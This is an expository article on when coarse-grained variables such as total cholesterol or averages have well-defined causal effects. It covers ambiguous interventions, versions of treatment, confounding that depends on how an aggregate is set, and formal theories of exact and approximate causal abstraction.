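# When coarse-grained variables have well-defined causal effects

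## Detailed states, coarse variables and interventions

A coarse-grained variable summarises a more detailed state of a system. The temperature of a gas summarises the motion of its molecules, the average income of a county summarises the incomes of its residents, and total cholesterol summarises the amounts of several kinds of cholesterol in the blood. Each value of the variable corresponds to many detailed states. Two counties can have the same average income even if one has a broad middle class and the other has a few millionaires and many poor households.

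Researchers routinely treat such summaries as causes. Economists estimate the effect of education on wages and of gross domestic product on democracy, and epidemiologists estimate the effect of body mass index on heart disease. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) point out that each of these supposed causes combines many finer quantities, which can have markedly different effects on the outcome. For example, a student may study engineering or Latin during an extra year of schooling. The claim that an extra year of education raises wages by a certain amount therefore has a definite meaning only if every way of adding the year has the same effect on wages, or if something determines which way people add it.

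The mathematical study of causation goes back to the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in 1921, and philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have since developed it into a general theory. The theory mostly takes its variables as given. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015) observe in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* that its standard methods look for causal relations among already defined variables. Whether a summary is suitable as such a variable is a separate question that needs its own vocabulary.

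### Structural causal models and the do-operation

A structural causal model is a set of variables together with a set of equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes. A model with a single cause X and a single outcome Y might have the equation

Y := 2X + U

where U stands for everything else that influences Y. The sign ":=" marks the equation as a causal law. In the account that Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, gives, such an equation holds however the variables on its right-hand side got their values, whether in the normal course of events or because an experimenter set them. If somebody raises X by 1 and leaves U alone, Y rises by 2. One can rearrange the equation into X = (Y − U)/2, and the numbers will still agree in any undisturbed case, but the new equation is false as a causal law: forcing Y up does nothing to X.

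An intervention sets a variable from outside, which the model represents by replacing that variable's equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob controls the gas level, the gas level and the igniter together control the flame, and the flame controls how well the meat cooks. With the knob on high and the igniter pressed, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If someone then holds the flame at low by some independent means, that fixed value replaces the flame's equation, and the meat comes out rare. The gas level stays high, because an intervention on a variable changes only what lies downstream of it.

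The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes such an intervention as do(X = x). P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when somebody sets X to x, while the ordinary conditional probability P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y when X is observed to be x. The two can differ greatly. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman named Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20 per cent of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On all other days both probabilities are 0.1, and the bananas have no influence on the migraines. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 when she has eaten a banana and 0.12 when she has not, because eating a banana is a sign of the deficiency. If somebody makes her eat one regardless of her potassium level, it is no longer a sign of the deficiency, and the probability of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8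 × 0.1 = 0.26, the same as if somebody made her go without. Randomised trials work on the same principle. A coin flip decides who takes a drug, so taking it carries no information about the reasons people normally would.

### Microstates, macrostates and cells

A micro-variable is a variable of the detailed description, and a microstate is a full assignment of values to all the micro-variables. In an image of three pixels, each either black or white, the pixels are the micro-variables and there are eight microstates. A macro-variable is a quantity computed from the microstate that has the same value for many microstates. The number of black pixels is a macro-variable with the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each value is a macrostate, and the coarse-graining map is the function that assigns each microstate its macrostate.

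All the microstates that share one macrostate form a cell. Here the cell for "one black pixel" has three members, since the black pixel can be on the left, in the middle or on the right. The cells for 0, 1, 2 and 3 black pixels have one, three, three and one members. The cells form a partition, meaning that every microstate belongs to exactly one of them. A different macro-variable, such as whether the two outer pixels match, divides the same eight microstates into different cells. The detailed description alone gives no reason to prefer either partition. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) notes that in practice macro-variables may arise because an instrument is too coarse to register the microstate or because a modeller chooses to describe a system by its higher-level features.

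A version of an intervention on a macro-variable is one way of carrying it out at the micro level. Setting the number of black pixels to one has three versions, one for each member of the cell. There are more if the starting image, or the route from it to the new one, also matters. Medical treatments have versions too. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Among mothers who count as having started, some go on for three months and others stop sooner, some supplement with other food, and some feed by bottle.

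### Constitution and causation

The pixels of an image constitute the number of black pixels rather than cause it. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) make this point about image features in general in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, comparing it to the way atoms constitute a table. Their test for the difference is whether the two things can be manipulated independently. With some ingenuity, one can set the flame of a grill without touching the gas, so the gas level and the flame can be cause and effect. But nobody can change the number of black pixels without changing at least one pixel. Tsao and colleagues accordingly link an aggregate to its components with an equals sign, as a definition that no experiment can break. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) applies the same idea to mental states and their physical basis, and concludes that it is incoherent to ask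 what would happen if one changed a mental state while holding its physical basis fixed.

Setting all the micro-variables fixes every macro-variable, but setting a macro-variable usually leaves the microstate open. In an example from Chalupka and colleagues, the exact firing times of all the neurons in a population determine whether it shows a 30-hertz rhythm, but setting the population to a 30-hertz rhythm leaves most of the firing times undetermined.

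Unlike the flame of the grill, a macro-variable M has no separate equation to replace, so do(M = m) means changing the microstate to some member of the cell for m. We must also specify how to choose that member. Chalupka and colleagues allow any member, which is safe because they build their macro-variables so that all members of a cell have the same effect. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) uses the maximum-entropy distribution over the cell, the most evenly spread one, and *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) samples a microstate from the cell.

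Choosing a microstate may not be enough to specify an intervention. Tsao and colleagues note that one must also decide whether the intervention cuts the components off from their usual causes or only forces them to add up to the right total. Two macro-variables can also depend on the same micro-variables. For example, an image's average brightness and the presence of a certain shape are both computed from the same pixels. To change only the brightness, one has to find an image that has the new brightness and still contains the shape, and sometimes no such image exists. In the extreme case, a quantity and its double cannot be two distinct causal variables, since nobody can change one without changing the other.

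### When an intervention has one result

The central question is when do(M = m) specifies a single experiment with a single result. The usual theory of intervention does not address this question. According to Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, researchers who disagree about the details of the theory all assume that when an ideal intervention sets a single variable, how it is set does not affect the rest of the system. This is a substantial assumption for macro-variables. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, warn against replacing three variables with their sum if different settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives a more pessimistic view, suggesting that much everyday causal talk concerns macro-variables whose effects depend so heavily on how one intervenes that it is hard to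 find any valid consistency condition for them, even a weak one.

No macro-variable passes or fails once and for all, because the answer depends on four things that a causal claim often leaves unstated.

Whether interventions on a variable are well defined depends partly on the outcome being studied. Under the rule for choosing variables that *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses, X is therefore suitable for studying an effect on Y only if interventions on X are well defined with respect to Y. Spirtes and Scheines construct a hypothetical case in which setting total cholesterol has a determinate effect on heart disease but an indeterminate effect on another disease, which depends on only one kind of cholesterol.

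The range of versions matters just as much. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (Huang, 2026), a mathematical study of data averaged over geographic zones, considers a zone with two equally weighted units. Changing the first unit's input changes that unit's outcome by twice as much, and the second unit's input has no effect. There are several ways to lower the average input by 1. Lowering both inputs by 1 lowers the average outcome by 1, lowering only the second input by 2 leaves it unchanged, and lowering only the first by 2 lowers it by 2. If the only permitted interventions shift both inputs equally, the effect is unambiguously 1. Beckers and Halpern build such a restriction into the model as a list of allowed interventions, which might be those under someone's control.

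Whether a coarse variable has a well-defined effect can depend on when the outcome is measured. Warming a room by one degree on average with a heater in the corner or with warm air from every side produces different temperatures at the window after a minute, but nearly the same temperature after an hour. Spirtes describes systems of this general kind, in which the initial conditions have approximately no effect after enough time. In other systems, small differences grow, so the results of two versions of an intervention are similar at first and diverge later.

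Finally, whether two versions count as the same treatment depends on the tolerance, which is how large a difference between their effects can be ignored. In practice, versions rarely have exactly the same effect, and applied researchers do not require it. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide to causal inference for anthropologists, requires only that differences in the form of an exposure not meaningfully change its effect. If two versions lower blood pressure by 9.8 and 10.1 units, a doctor who cares about differences of 2 units can count them as one treatment, but a researcher who cares about differences of 0.1 has to count them as two.

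### Predicting an outcome, affecting it and being used

A macro-variable can be related to an outcome in three ways that are easy to confuse. It predicts the outcome if observing its value changes the probability of the outcome. It has a well-defined effect on the outcome if setting it to a given value has the same consequence however this is done. The system uses it if some step in the process leading to the outcome responds to the macro-variable's value, regardless of the underlying microstate, and passes the influence on. For example, the gates in a digital circuit respond to whether a voltage counts as 0 or 1.

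A variable can predict an outcome without affecting it. A barometer forecasts the weather, for example, but moving its needle does not change the weather. Chalupka and colleagues built the same situation into artificial images in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*. Drawing a horizontal bar in an image raises the probability of a certain behaviour from 0.17 to 0.83. A vertical bar is also correlated with the behaviour, but only because a hidden factor causes both, so drawing one has no effect on the behaviour. A variable can also affect an outcome while barely predicting it. In a house with a good thermostat, the boiler's output is almost no help in predicting the indoor temperature, which hardly varies, yet turning the boiler up by hand would warm the rooms.

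An aggregate can have a well-defined effect on an outcome even if the system never uses that aggregate. In the linear models that Tsao and colleagues study, an aggregate has an unambiguous effect under, roughly, either of two conditions: each component has the same effect on the outcome, or the components' influence passes through the aggregate. Suppose a shop weighs a customer's whole bag of fruit and charges by the kilo. At a market, the customer buys each piece from a different stall, and every stall charges the same price per kilo as the shop. In both places, spending depends only on the total weight, not on the mix of apples and pears, so total weight has a well-defined effect on spending. But only the shop uses total weight, since no scale at the market ever carries the whole bag. Swapping fruit of equal weight leaves spending unchanged in both places, so it can't distinguish them.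 Pressing a thumb on the shop's scale reveals the difference because it raises the bill for the whole bag without changing the fruit. The same distinction arises for concepts in neural networks, where an experimenter can change the intermediate steps directly.

A process can also use a coarse variable that has no well-defined effect on the outcome. If the shop adds a fee for imported fruit, it still weighs the bag and charges by the kilo, but two bags of the same weight can now cost different amounts.

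## How one coarse intervention can have several effects

Total cholesterol is the standard example of a coarse variable whose effect depends on how someone sets it. Spirtes and Scheines analyzed this example in 2004 using invented numbers. Suppose researchers find that people with high cholesterol have more heart disease, so they recommend diets that lower cholesterol. They don't know that cholesterol comes in two kinds, LDL (low-density lipoprotein), which causes heart disease, and HDL (high-density lipoprotein), which prevents it. These diets change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so experiments with different diets give conflicting results.

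### Total cholesterol

In the model, HDL and LDL can each be low or high. Total cholesterol is Low if both are low, High if both are high, and Medium if only one is high. HDL is high in 20 per cent of people and LDL in 40 per cent, independently of each other. HDL also influences another illness, Disease 1, and LDL influences Disease 2. Spirtes and Scheines give two versions of the example, which differ only in the probabilities of heart disease.

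| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Heart disease, first example | Heart disease, second example | Disease 1 | Disease 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

In the first example, setting total cholesterol to Low or to High has a definite result because only one combination of HDL and LDL produces each level, but two combinations produce Medium. A drug that leaves patients with high HDL and low LDL gives them a 0.1 probability of heart disease, while one that leaves them with low HDL and high LDL gives them a probability of 0.8. The rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so the first drug protects patients and the second harms them, although both set total cholesterol to Medium. Setting total cholesterol to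 Medium is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, which is an intervention whose versions have different effects on the outcome in question.

Spirtes and Scheines consider four answers to the question of what setting total cholesterol to Medium does to heart disease. The most informative answer is that the probability of heart disease will be either 0.1 or 0.8. A Bayesian could instead put a prior probability on each version of the intervention and average the results. Somebody who thought the high-HDL version three times as likely as the other would expect 0.275, a figure that neither version produces. A third answer is "can't tell". The fourth, which they call misleading, is to report only one of the possible numbers, such as 0.1.

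A randomised trial gives this misleading answer. Random assignment varies who takes the drug but not how the drug changes cholesterol, because every treated patient takes the same one. If the drug raises HDL, the trial will find a probability of 0.1. A larger trial will only reduce the margin of error, and a second team using the same drug will replicate the result. The problem appears only when somebody tries a different drug, and even then the two teams may look for the explanation in their patients or methods. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that this kind of hidden ambiguity may help explain why experiments in medicine and psychology fail to replicate, and why they disagree with observational studies.

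### When the versions agree

In the second example, both kinds of cholesterol are harmful, and only their total matters for heart disease. Both versions of Medium give a 0.3 probability of heart disease, so the effect is determinate, and a doctor who wants to prevent heart disease doesn't need to know which version a drug produces. The doctor does need to know this to prevent Disease 1 or Disease 2. The probability of Disease 1 is 0.9 under one version and 0.2 under the other, and the probability of Disease 2 is 0.3 under the first and 0.8 under the second.

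Determinate effects conflict with faithfulness, an assumption that most methods for inferring causes from data rely on. Under this assumption, any independence between two variables in the data, including independence given a third variable, follows from the causal graph alone, whatever the strengths of the individual influences. In the second example, HDL and LDL give no further information about the risk of heart disease once total cholesterol is known. The graph does not imply this, since it has arrows from both HDL and LDL to heart disease. The independence holds only because two entries in the table are exactly equal, and it would fail if one of them were 0.31.

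The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact coincidences of this sort have probability zero under any ordinary prior over the strengths. By the same reasoning, determinate manipulations would practically never occur, so Spirtes and Scheines use a modified assumption that allows them. This seems right, because the equality need not be a coincidence. If some process in the body responded only to total cholesterol, as the shop's scale responds only to the weight of the whole bag, the two entries would have to be equal.

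Observational data sometimes show signs that an intervention is ambiguous. Suppose researchers record total cholesterol and all three illnesses but don't know about HDL and LDL. In the first example, among people with Medium cholesterol, the probability of heart disease is 0.36 for those with Disease 1 and 0.77 for those without it, because Disease 1 indicates high HDL. In the second example, it is 0.3 for both groups. A search procedure that allows for ambiguity can therefore recover the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease in the second example, but returns "can't tell" in the first. It also returns "can't tell" for the effect of total cholesterol on Disease 1, where a procedure that assumes there is no ambiguity wrongly reports no effect. These signs appear only if the researchers happen to have measured something that tracks the hidden components.

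Studies that use natural experiments have the same weakness as trials. Economists who cannot randomise often use an instrumental variable, which shifts the treatment and has no other connection with the outcome. One well-known study used people's quarter of birth as an instrument to estimate the effect of education on wages. Tsao and colleagues show that if the treatment is an aggregate, the estimate depends on which components the instrument moves. In one of their simulations, the treatment is the sum of two components, and a unit of the first raises the outcome by 1 while a unit of the second raises it by 2. An instrument that moves both equally yields an estimate of 1.5. But a policy that added one unit of the first component alone would raise the outcome by only 1, and a policy that added two units of the first and removed one of the second would leave the outcome unchanged, even though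 both policies raise the total by 1.

A different instrument for the same treatment would probably give a different estimate. Economists usually say this is because each instrument may affect a different part of the population. Tsao and colleagues point out that such differences can also arise within a single person, because the treatment has different components.

### Versions of treatment in epidemiology

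Epidemiologists met the same problem in the theory of potential outcomes, which assigns each person an outcome for every treatment they might receive. The usual notation for the outcome under treatment a is Y(a), which makes sense only if treatment a has one version or all its versions give the same result. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write Y(a, k) for the outcome when a person receives treatment a by means k. If the treatment is an operation, k might be the surgeon. The versions are irrelevant to an outcome if Y(a, k) is the same for every k. The treatments being compared can also differ in how many versions they have. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* notes that donor livers vary in quality, whereas going without a transplant has only one version.

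Even when versions of a treatment have different effects, an ordinary study can estimate a well-defined effect of having everyone take the treatment rather than the alternative, with each person getting the version they would get under current arrangements. VanderWeele and Hernán show that researchers can estimate this without recording who received which version, provided they adjust for anything that influences both whether people are treated and which version they get.

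In an invented example, patients recover with probability 0.5 without surgery, 0.7 with the first surgeon and 0.9 with the second. Members of one health plan have surgery more often than other people and are also more likely to get the first surgeon. If everyone had surgery, 57 per cent would go to the first surgeon, and surgery would raise the recovery rate by 0.286. A simple comparison of patients with and without surgery gives 0.271, because members of that plan, who more often get the less successful surgeon, are overrepresented among surgical patients. The health plan biases the comparison even though it affects recovery only through surgery and the choice of surgeon.

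The estimate also depends on the conditions under which the researchers obtained it. "Surgery is better on average" means that it is better given how surgeons are currently assigned. VanderWeele and Hernán note that if the best version of the alternative is rare, giving it to everyone might still be better than giving them any version of the treatment.

Researchers often create several versions of a treatment by dividing a continuous scale in two. VanderWeele and Hernán illustrate this with data on 229 older adults in Chicago, whose loneliness was measured on a scale from 20 to 80. If everyone above 35 counts as lonely, loneliness raises a later score for depressive symptoms by an estimated 2.44 points on a 60-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 4.85). If the study has adjusted for every confounder, this figure estimates the effect in a hypothetical experiment that nobody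 could carry out. The experimenter would draw a loneliness score for each participant at random, either from the scores of similar people above 35 or from those of similar people at or below 35, and then make the participant exactly that lonely.

### The dispute over obesity

Researchers disagree about whether a causal question is worth asking when the versions of the intervention are unspecified. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argued that observational studies of obesity and mortality do not support a meaningful causal conclusion, because they do not specify which interventions on body mass index they compare. A person can reach an index of 20 in several ways, which may have different effects on lifespan. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, reject this position but illustrate it with hypothetical figures.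 Exercise might prevent 100,000 deaths a year among obese people, diet 50,000, the two together 120,000, and liposuction none. On Hernán and Taubman's view, none of these figures is the number of deaths due to obesity.

Vandenbroucke and colleagues object that the proposed replacements are just as vague. An hour of strenuous exercise a day can mean running, cycling or boxing, which may have very different effects on mortality. Running can mean sprinting or middle-distance running, and sprinting can mean 100 metres or 200. If researchers had to establish that an intervention was fully specified before they could study it, they would never begin. Vandenbroucke and colleagues add that medical researchers have often identified a state of the body as a cause before anyone could change it. For example, researchers considered high cholesterol a cause of cardiovascular disease long before statins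 existed. Sometimes the means of intervening also hardly matters. Drugs that lower blood pressure work through quite different mechanisms, but in general they all bring the expected benefit.

The regress is a good argument against demanding a complete specification of an intervention, but it does not remove the ambiguity. Researchers can end the regress by stating how much the effect may vary between versions of the intervention. They can then compare versions to find out which differences to ignore, sometimes long after the first studies, as they have done with blood-pressure drugs. Several mechanisms for lowering blood pressure lead to similar benefits, so lowering it has a nearly determinate effect. This supports treating blood pressure as a cause but leaves the case of obesity open.

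A claim about a vague intervention can also be informative when the intervention has no single effect. If every feasible way of losing weight prevented between 50,000 and 120,000 deaths, the claim that obesity shortens life would be a sound guide to action, although no single number would express the effect. If liposuction is included, the range includes zero, and a policy-maker has to know which method will be used. In the first cholesterol example, even the sign of the effect is unknown, because the rates for the two versions of Medium lie on opposite sides of the population rate.

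### When the direction of causation depends on the intervention

So far, the cause and the effect have kept their places, and only the size or sign of the effect has varied. In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia give a small model in which the direction varies too. It has four micro-variables and two equations:

Y₁ := X₁

X₂ := Y₂

Suppose a shop advertises in two towns. Let X₁ and X₂ be its spending on advertising in the first and second town, and Y₁ and Y₂ its sales there, in suitable units. In the first town, advertising brings in customers. In the second, advertising has no effect, but the shop spends a fixed share of its sales on advertising. The macro-variables are the average of X₁ and X₂ and the average of Y₁ and Y₂.

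An experimenter who works only in the first town finds that raising X₁ by 2 also raises Y₁ by 2, so average advertising and average sales both rise by 1. Raising Y₁ by 2 directly increases average sales but doesn't change average advertising. The experimenter naturally concludes that average advertising causes average sales. A second experimenter, who works only in the second town, finds that raising X₂ doesn't change average sales, while raising Y₂ by 2 raises both averages by 1. This experimenter will conclude that average sales cause average advertising.

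Neither has made a mistake, and they agree on the detailed model. Experimenters who can act in both towns can produce almost any result. For example, raising X₁ by 4 and lowering X₂ by 2 increases average advertising by 1 and average sales by 2. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that even the direction of causation between the averages depends on which actions are available, as well as on the system.

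One proposal makes explicit how causal direction depends on the available actions. It first lists the elementary actions, then infers the causal direction from them. Suppose an urn contains red and blue balls, and a player may swap a ball of one color for a ball of the other, or add or remove red balls. Every action that changes the number of blue balls also changes the number of red ones, but some actions change only the number of red balls. Under the proposed definition, the number of blue balls is therefore a cause of the number of red balls. If the player could add and remove blue balls instead of red, the direction would be reversed. The definition gives a clear answer, but the quality of that answer depends on the list of actions, and two people with different lists can still disagree.

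Janzing and Garrido Mejia also describe everyday cases in which the effect of changing a variable depends on how someone changes it. If someone persuades a household not to run the dishwasher this hour, the household uses less electricity now. Its use may rise later, depending on whether the residents postpone the load or wash up by hand. A strict speed limit reduces the traffic on a road partly by sending drivers to other roads, while better public transport reduces it without diverting them. Specifying which component changes doesn't determine the effect in these cases, because the way of changing it has consequences of its own.

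### Confounding that appears and disappears

Two variables are confounded if something other than the first's effect on the second, typically a common cause, contributes to their association. Researchers often check for confounding by comparing observation with experiment. If P(Y | X = x) differs from P(Y | do(X = x)), as it did for bananas and migraines, they conclude that X and Y are confounded. *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) shows that for aggregates, the result of this check depends on the version of the intervention.

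Their example has two identical shops that sell the same two products. Sales of the two products vary independently, and revenue is the number sold of each product times its price, added together. There is no confounding at the level of individual products. The owners want to know how total revenue depends on the total number of items sold. Suppose the prices are 10 and 2 and sales of both products vary equally. In past records, each extra item is then associated with 6 of extra revenue on average, because it is equally likely to be either product.

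The owner of shop A sets total sales to a chosen number and reproduces the mix of products that the records show for that total. Each extra item brings in 6, as in the records, so the owner concludes that the relation is unconfounded. The owner of shop B leaves the expensive product alone and reaches the chosen total by advertising the cheap one. Each extra item then brings in 2. Sales and revenue have no hidden common cause, although the usual reasoning would infer one from the gap between 6 and 2. In the equation that the owner of shop B would write for revenue, the leftover term is the price difference between the two products multiplied by sales of the expensive one. That term is correlated with total sales, as a confounder would be.

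The reverse can also happen, where a confounded relation looks unconfounded. Suppose the shop also sells the two products at discounted prices of 4 and 1, and every customer who buys a discounted item also buys the same product at full price. Discounted sales now confound the relation between full-price sales and revenue, because they rise with full-price sales and also add revenue. In the records, each extra full-price item goes with an average of 8.5 in extra revenue, with 6 from the item itself and 2.5 from the discounted item sold alongside it. An owner who changes only full-price sales can still get 8.5 per extra item if about 81 per cent of the extra items are the more expensive product. With a suitable amount of random variation in the mix, the experiment's results match the records completely, so comparing the two does not reveal the confounding.

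This works only because the full prices differ. If both were 6, every extra full-price item would bring in 6 whatever the mix, and the gap between 6 and 8.5 would reveal the confounding. Zhu and colleagues show more generally that, in linear models with normally distributed variables, an intervention can hide the confounding if the components' effects differ enough. If the components all have the same effect, no intervention can hide it, so comparing experiment with observation has its usual meaning. For other aggregates, a disagreement between a trial and an observational study may reflect a hidden common cause, a difference in versions or both, and agreement does not rule out either.

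## The condition that makes a coarse intervention well defined

A coarse model is a causal abstraction of a detailed model of the same system if their predictions agree whenever the interventions match. Researchers formalized this idea in 2017. Others tightened the definition in 2019, after finding pairs of models that met the original version although neither was a reasonable summary of the other.

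### Two routes to one prediction

The shop in the earlier example weighs a customer's whole bag of fruit and charges by the kilo. The customer could work out the bill by keeping track of every piece of fruit up to the till, or by finding the weight of the bag, ignoring what is in it, and multiplying by the price per kilo. Weight has a well-defined effect on the bill if both methods always give the same amount.

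In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues express this idea as an equation. Let τ be the coarse-graining map, and let ω be a function that translates each micro-level intervention i into an intervention on the macro-variables. The two models match if, for every permitted i,

τ(P(micro | do(i))) = P(macro | do(ω(i)))

The left side is the result of intervening in the detailed model and then coarse-graining the outcome. The right side is the result of coarse-graining the intervention and then carrying it out in the coarse model. Both sides are probability distributions because background conditions vary. Mathematicians draw such an equation as a square, with the starting point and the result at opposite corners, and say the square commutes if both routes lead to the same result.

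The square can commute only if all versions of a macro-intervention have the same effect on the model's macro-variables. Suppose i and j are two versions of the same macro-intervention, so that ω(i) = ω(j). The right-hand side is then the same for both, so if the square commutes, the left-hand sides must be equal too. For example, once the shop adds its fee for imported fruit, no equation for the bill in terms of weight alone can match every bag. A difference in taste between bags doesn't matter, because taste isn't a macro-variable in the model.

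Rubenstein and colleagues call the coarse model an exact transformation of the detailed one if this equation holds and ω meets two further requirements. Every macro-intervention must have at least one version, and if someone can carry out one micro-level intervention by adding to another, the same must be true of their translations. To see why the second requirement is needed, suppose a household has two bank accounts, one that holds £1,000 unless someone empties it and one that varies, and the coarse model contains only the total. Emptying the varying account sets the total to £1,000, and emptying both sets it to zero. Someone who has emptied the varying account can go on to empty the other, but nobody can hold the total at £1,000 and also set it to zero. The equation can still hold for each intervention separately, so it does not rule out this mismatch.

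Averages can pass this test. Suppose n inputs have linear effects on m outputs, and each input's effects on all the outputs add up to the same number a. The average output then rises by an/m for each unit increase in the average input, however the increase is spread over the inputs. For example, with two inputs, three outputs and a = 6, a unit increase in one input might raise only the first output, by 6, while a unit increase in the other raises every output by 2. Raising the average input by 1 raises the inputs by 2 in total, so the outputs rise by 12 in total and by 4 on average. The permitted interventions must set all the inputs at once, because if only some were set, the average would still vary with the rest.

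### Closing the loopholes

Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformations are too easy to find. One reason is that the equation compares probability distributions, so it places no constraint on cases with probability zero. Suppose the shop charges the fee for imported fruit, but in the detailed model no bag ever contains any and the permitted interventions never add any. A coarse model in which the bill is always weight times price is then an exact transformation, even though it would give the wrong bill for a bag with imported fruit. In the extreme case, where only one set of background conditions has positive probability and the only permitted intervention is to do nothing, two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other.

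A uniform transformation has to work for every probability distribution over the background conditions of the detailed model. Beckers and Halpern prove that this holds exactly when each setting of the detailed background conditions has a matching setting of the coarse ones, for which both models give the same macrostate under every permitted intervention.

A modeller using a uniform transformation can still choose how interventions translate between models. Suppose that in one model a switch controls a lamp, and the only permitted interventions set the switch. In a second model the switch and lamp are unconnected, and the only permitted interventions set both on or both off. If "set the switch" translates as "set both", each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though only the first contains a causal link.

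Beckers and Halpern remove this freedom by deriving ω from the coarse-graining map. They take every microstate that an intervention leaves possible and coarse-grain it. If the resulting macrostates are exactly those that some macro-intervention would leave possible, the two interventions correspond. In the three-pixel image, setting all the pixels so that one is black sets the number of black pixels to one. Setting only the left pixel to black leaves one, two or three black pixels possible. Setting the count allows only one value and not intervening allows all four, so setting only the left pixel has no macro-level counterpart. In the lamp example, both models have the same states and the coarse-graining map leaves each state unchanged, so setting the switch in one model can only correspond to setting the switch in the other, and the models no longer match.

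A modeller could also cheat by making the coarse model richer than the detailed one. They could add a variable that is "on" in every macrostate that corresponds to some microstate, then write arbitrary equations for what happens when it is "off". Beckers and Halpern therefore require every macrostate to correspond to at least one microstate. A coarse model is an abstraction in their sense if it meets this requirement, uses the derived translation and agrees with the detailed model case by case.

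An abstraction still depends on the list of permitted interventions, and a short list can omit interventions on which the two models disagree. A strong abstraction removes the list by requiring every intervention in the coarse model to have a version, and the square to commute for every micro-level intervention that has a translation. This requirement can be too strict. Suppose the detailed model describes an object's mass, velocity and height, and the coarse model describes its kinetic and potential energy. After the mass is set, a suitable velocity and height could still produce any pair of energies, so the rule translates "set the mass" as "do nothing". But doubling the mass doubles both energies if velocity and height stay the same, so the coarse model is not a strong abstraction. It is still an ordinary abstraction if the permitted interventions set mass, velocity and height together.

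A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which each macro-variable has its own group of micro-variables, and the groups do not overlap. The two energies fail this requirement as well, because both depend on mass. Overlap can also make it impossible to set macro-variables separately, as with an image's brightness and a shape in it. Merging the variables sometimes helps. For example, the number of black pixels in the upper half of a square black-and-white grid and the number in the left half cannot be set independently, but a single count for the combined area avoids the problem. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstractions to be the most common kind in practice, though they see uses for the weaker definitions.

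### A linear example

Suppose two inputs, neither of which can be negative, determine an outcome:

Y = aX₁ + bX₂

Let the macro-variable be their sum, M = X₁ + X₂. If somebody sets M to m, then X₂ = m − X₁, and so

Y = bm + (a − b)X₁

Since X₁ can be anything from 0 to m, Y can be anything between bm and am, a range of width |a − b|m. Every m gives a single value of Y only if a = b. With a = 1, b = 0.8 and m = 10, Y ranges from 8, when X₂ = 10, to 10, when X₁ = 10.

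The range depends on which microstates are possible. If the inputs could be negative, X₁ = 110 and X₂ = −100 would also add up to 10 and would give Y = 30, and the range of Y would be unbounded. The range also grows with m, so someone who can ignore differences of 0.5 in Y can treat M as having a well-defined effect as long as M is at most 2.5.

The weighted sum M′ = aX₁ + bX₂ removes the ambiguity, because every microstate with the same M′ has the same Y. But the effect of M′ on a second outcome, such as Z = 0.5X₁ + X₂, can still be ambiguous. With a = 1 and b = 0.8, one can set M′ to 8 with X₁ = 8 and X₂ = 0, or with X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 10. Y is 8 in both cases, but Z is 4 in the first and 10 in the second. M′ has a well-defined effect on another linear outcome only if that outcome's coefficients are in the same proportion as a and b.

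In a linear system, k outcomes generally require k different weighted sums of the inputs. If a thousand inputs affect three outcomes, three sums can replace the thousand inputs. With two inputs and two outcomes, there are generally as many sums as inputs, so one might as well keep X₁ and X₂.

### Approximate abstraction

Few real summaries make the square commute exactly. The ideal gas law, for example, is inaccurate for real gases but still useful. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) therefore measure how far apart the two routes end. The researcher chooses a distance between macrostates according to which errors matter. The worst-case error is the largest distance between the two routes' macrostates across all permitted micro-level interventions and background conditions. It is calculated using the matching of detailed to coarse background conditions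 that makes this error smallest. A coarse model is an α-approximate abstraction if the error is at most α, and the abstraction is exact when α is zero.

In the linear example, a coarse model could use the equation Y = 0.9M. At M = 10 it predicts 9, while the true value lies between 8 and 10, so the worst-case error for M up to 10 is 1. No other prediction at M = 10 has a smaller worst-case error, because the two extreme versions give values of Y that are 2 apart.

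The worst case can be far from anything that happens in practice. Beckers and colleagues point out that when people set a room to 70°F, they disregard the possibility of making one corner extremely hot and freezing the rest so that the average is 70°F. A heater with a fan will almost always spread the warmth fairly evenly. To use such knowledge, Beckers and colleagues introduce an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each version of a macro-intervention. They average the error over the versions and the background conditions, then take the largest average across macro-interventions. They also define an error that counts only serious mistakes, as the probability that the two routes end at least a chosen distance apart.

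Suppose there are three ways to set M to 10: dividing it equally between the inputs, putting it all in X₁ and putting it all in X₂. If people divide it equally 98 per cent of the time and use each of the others 1 per cent of the time, the average error of the prediction is 0.02. The worst-case error is still 1, and the probability of an error of at least 0.5 is 2 per cent.

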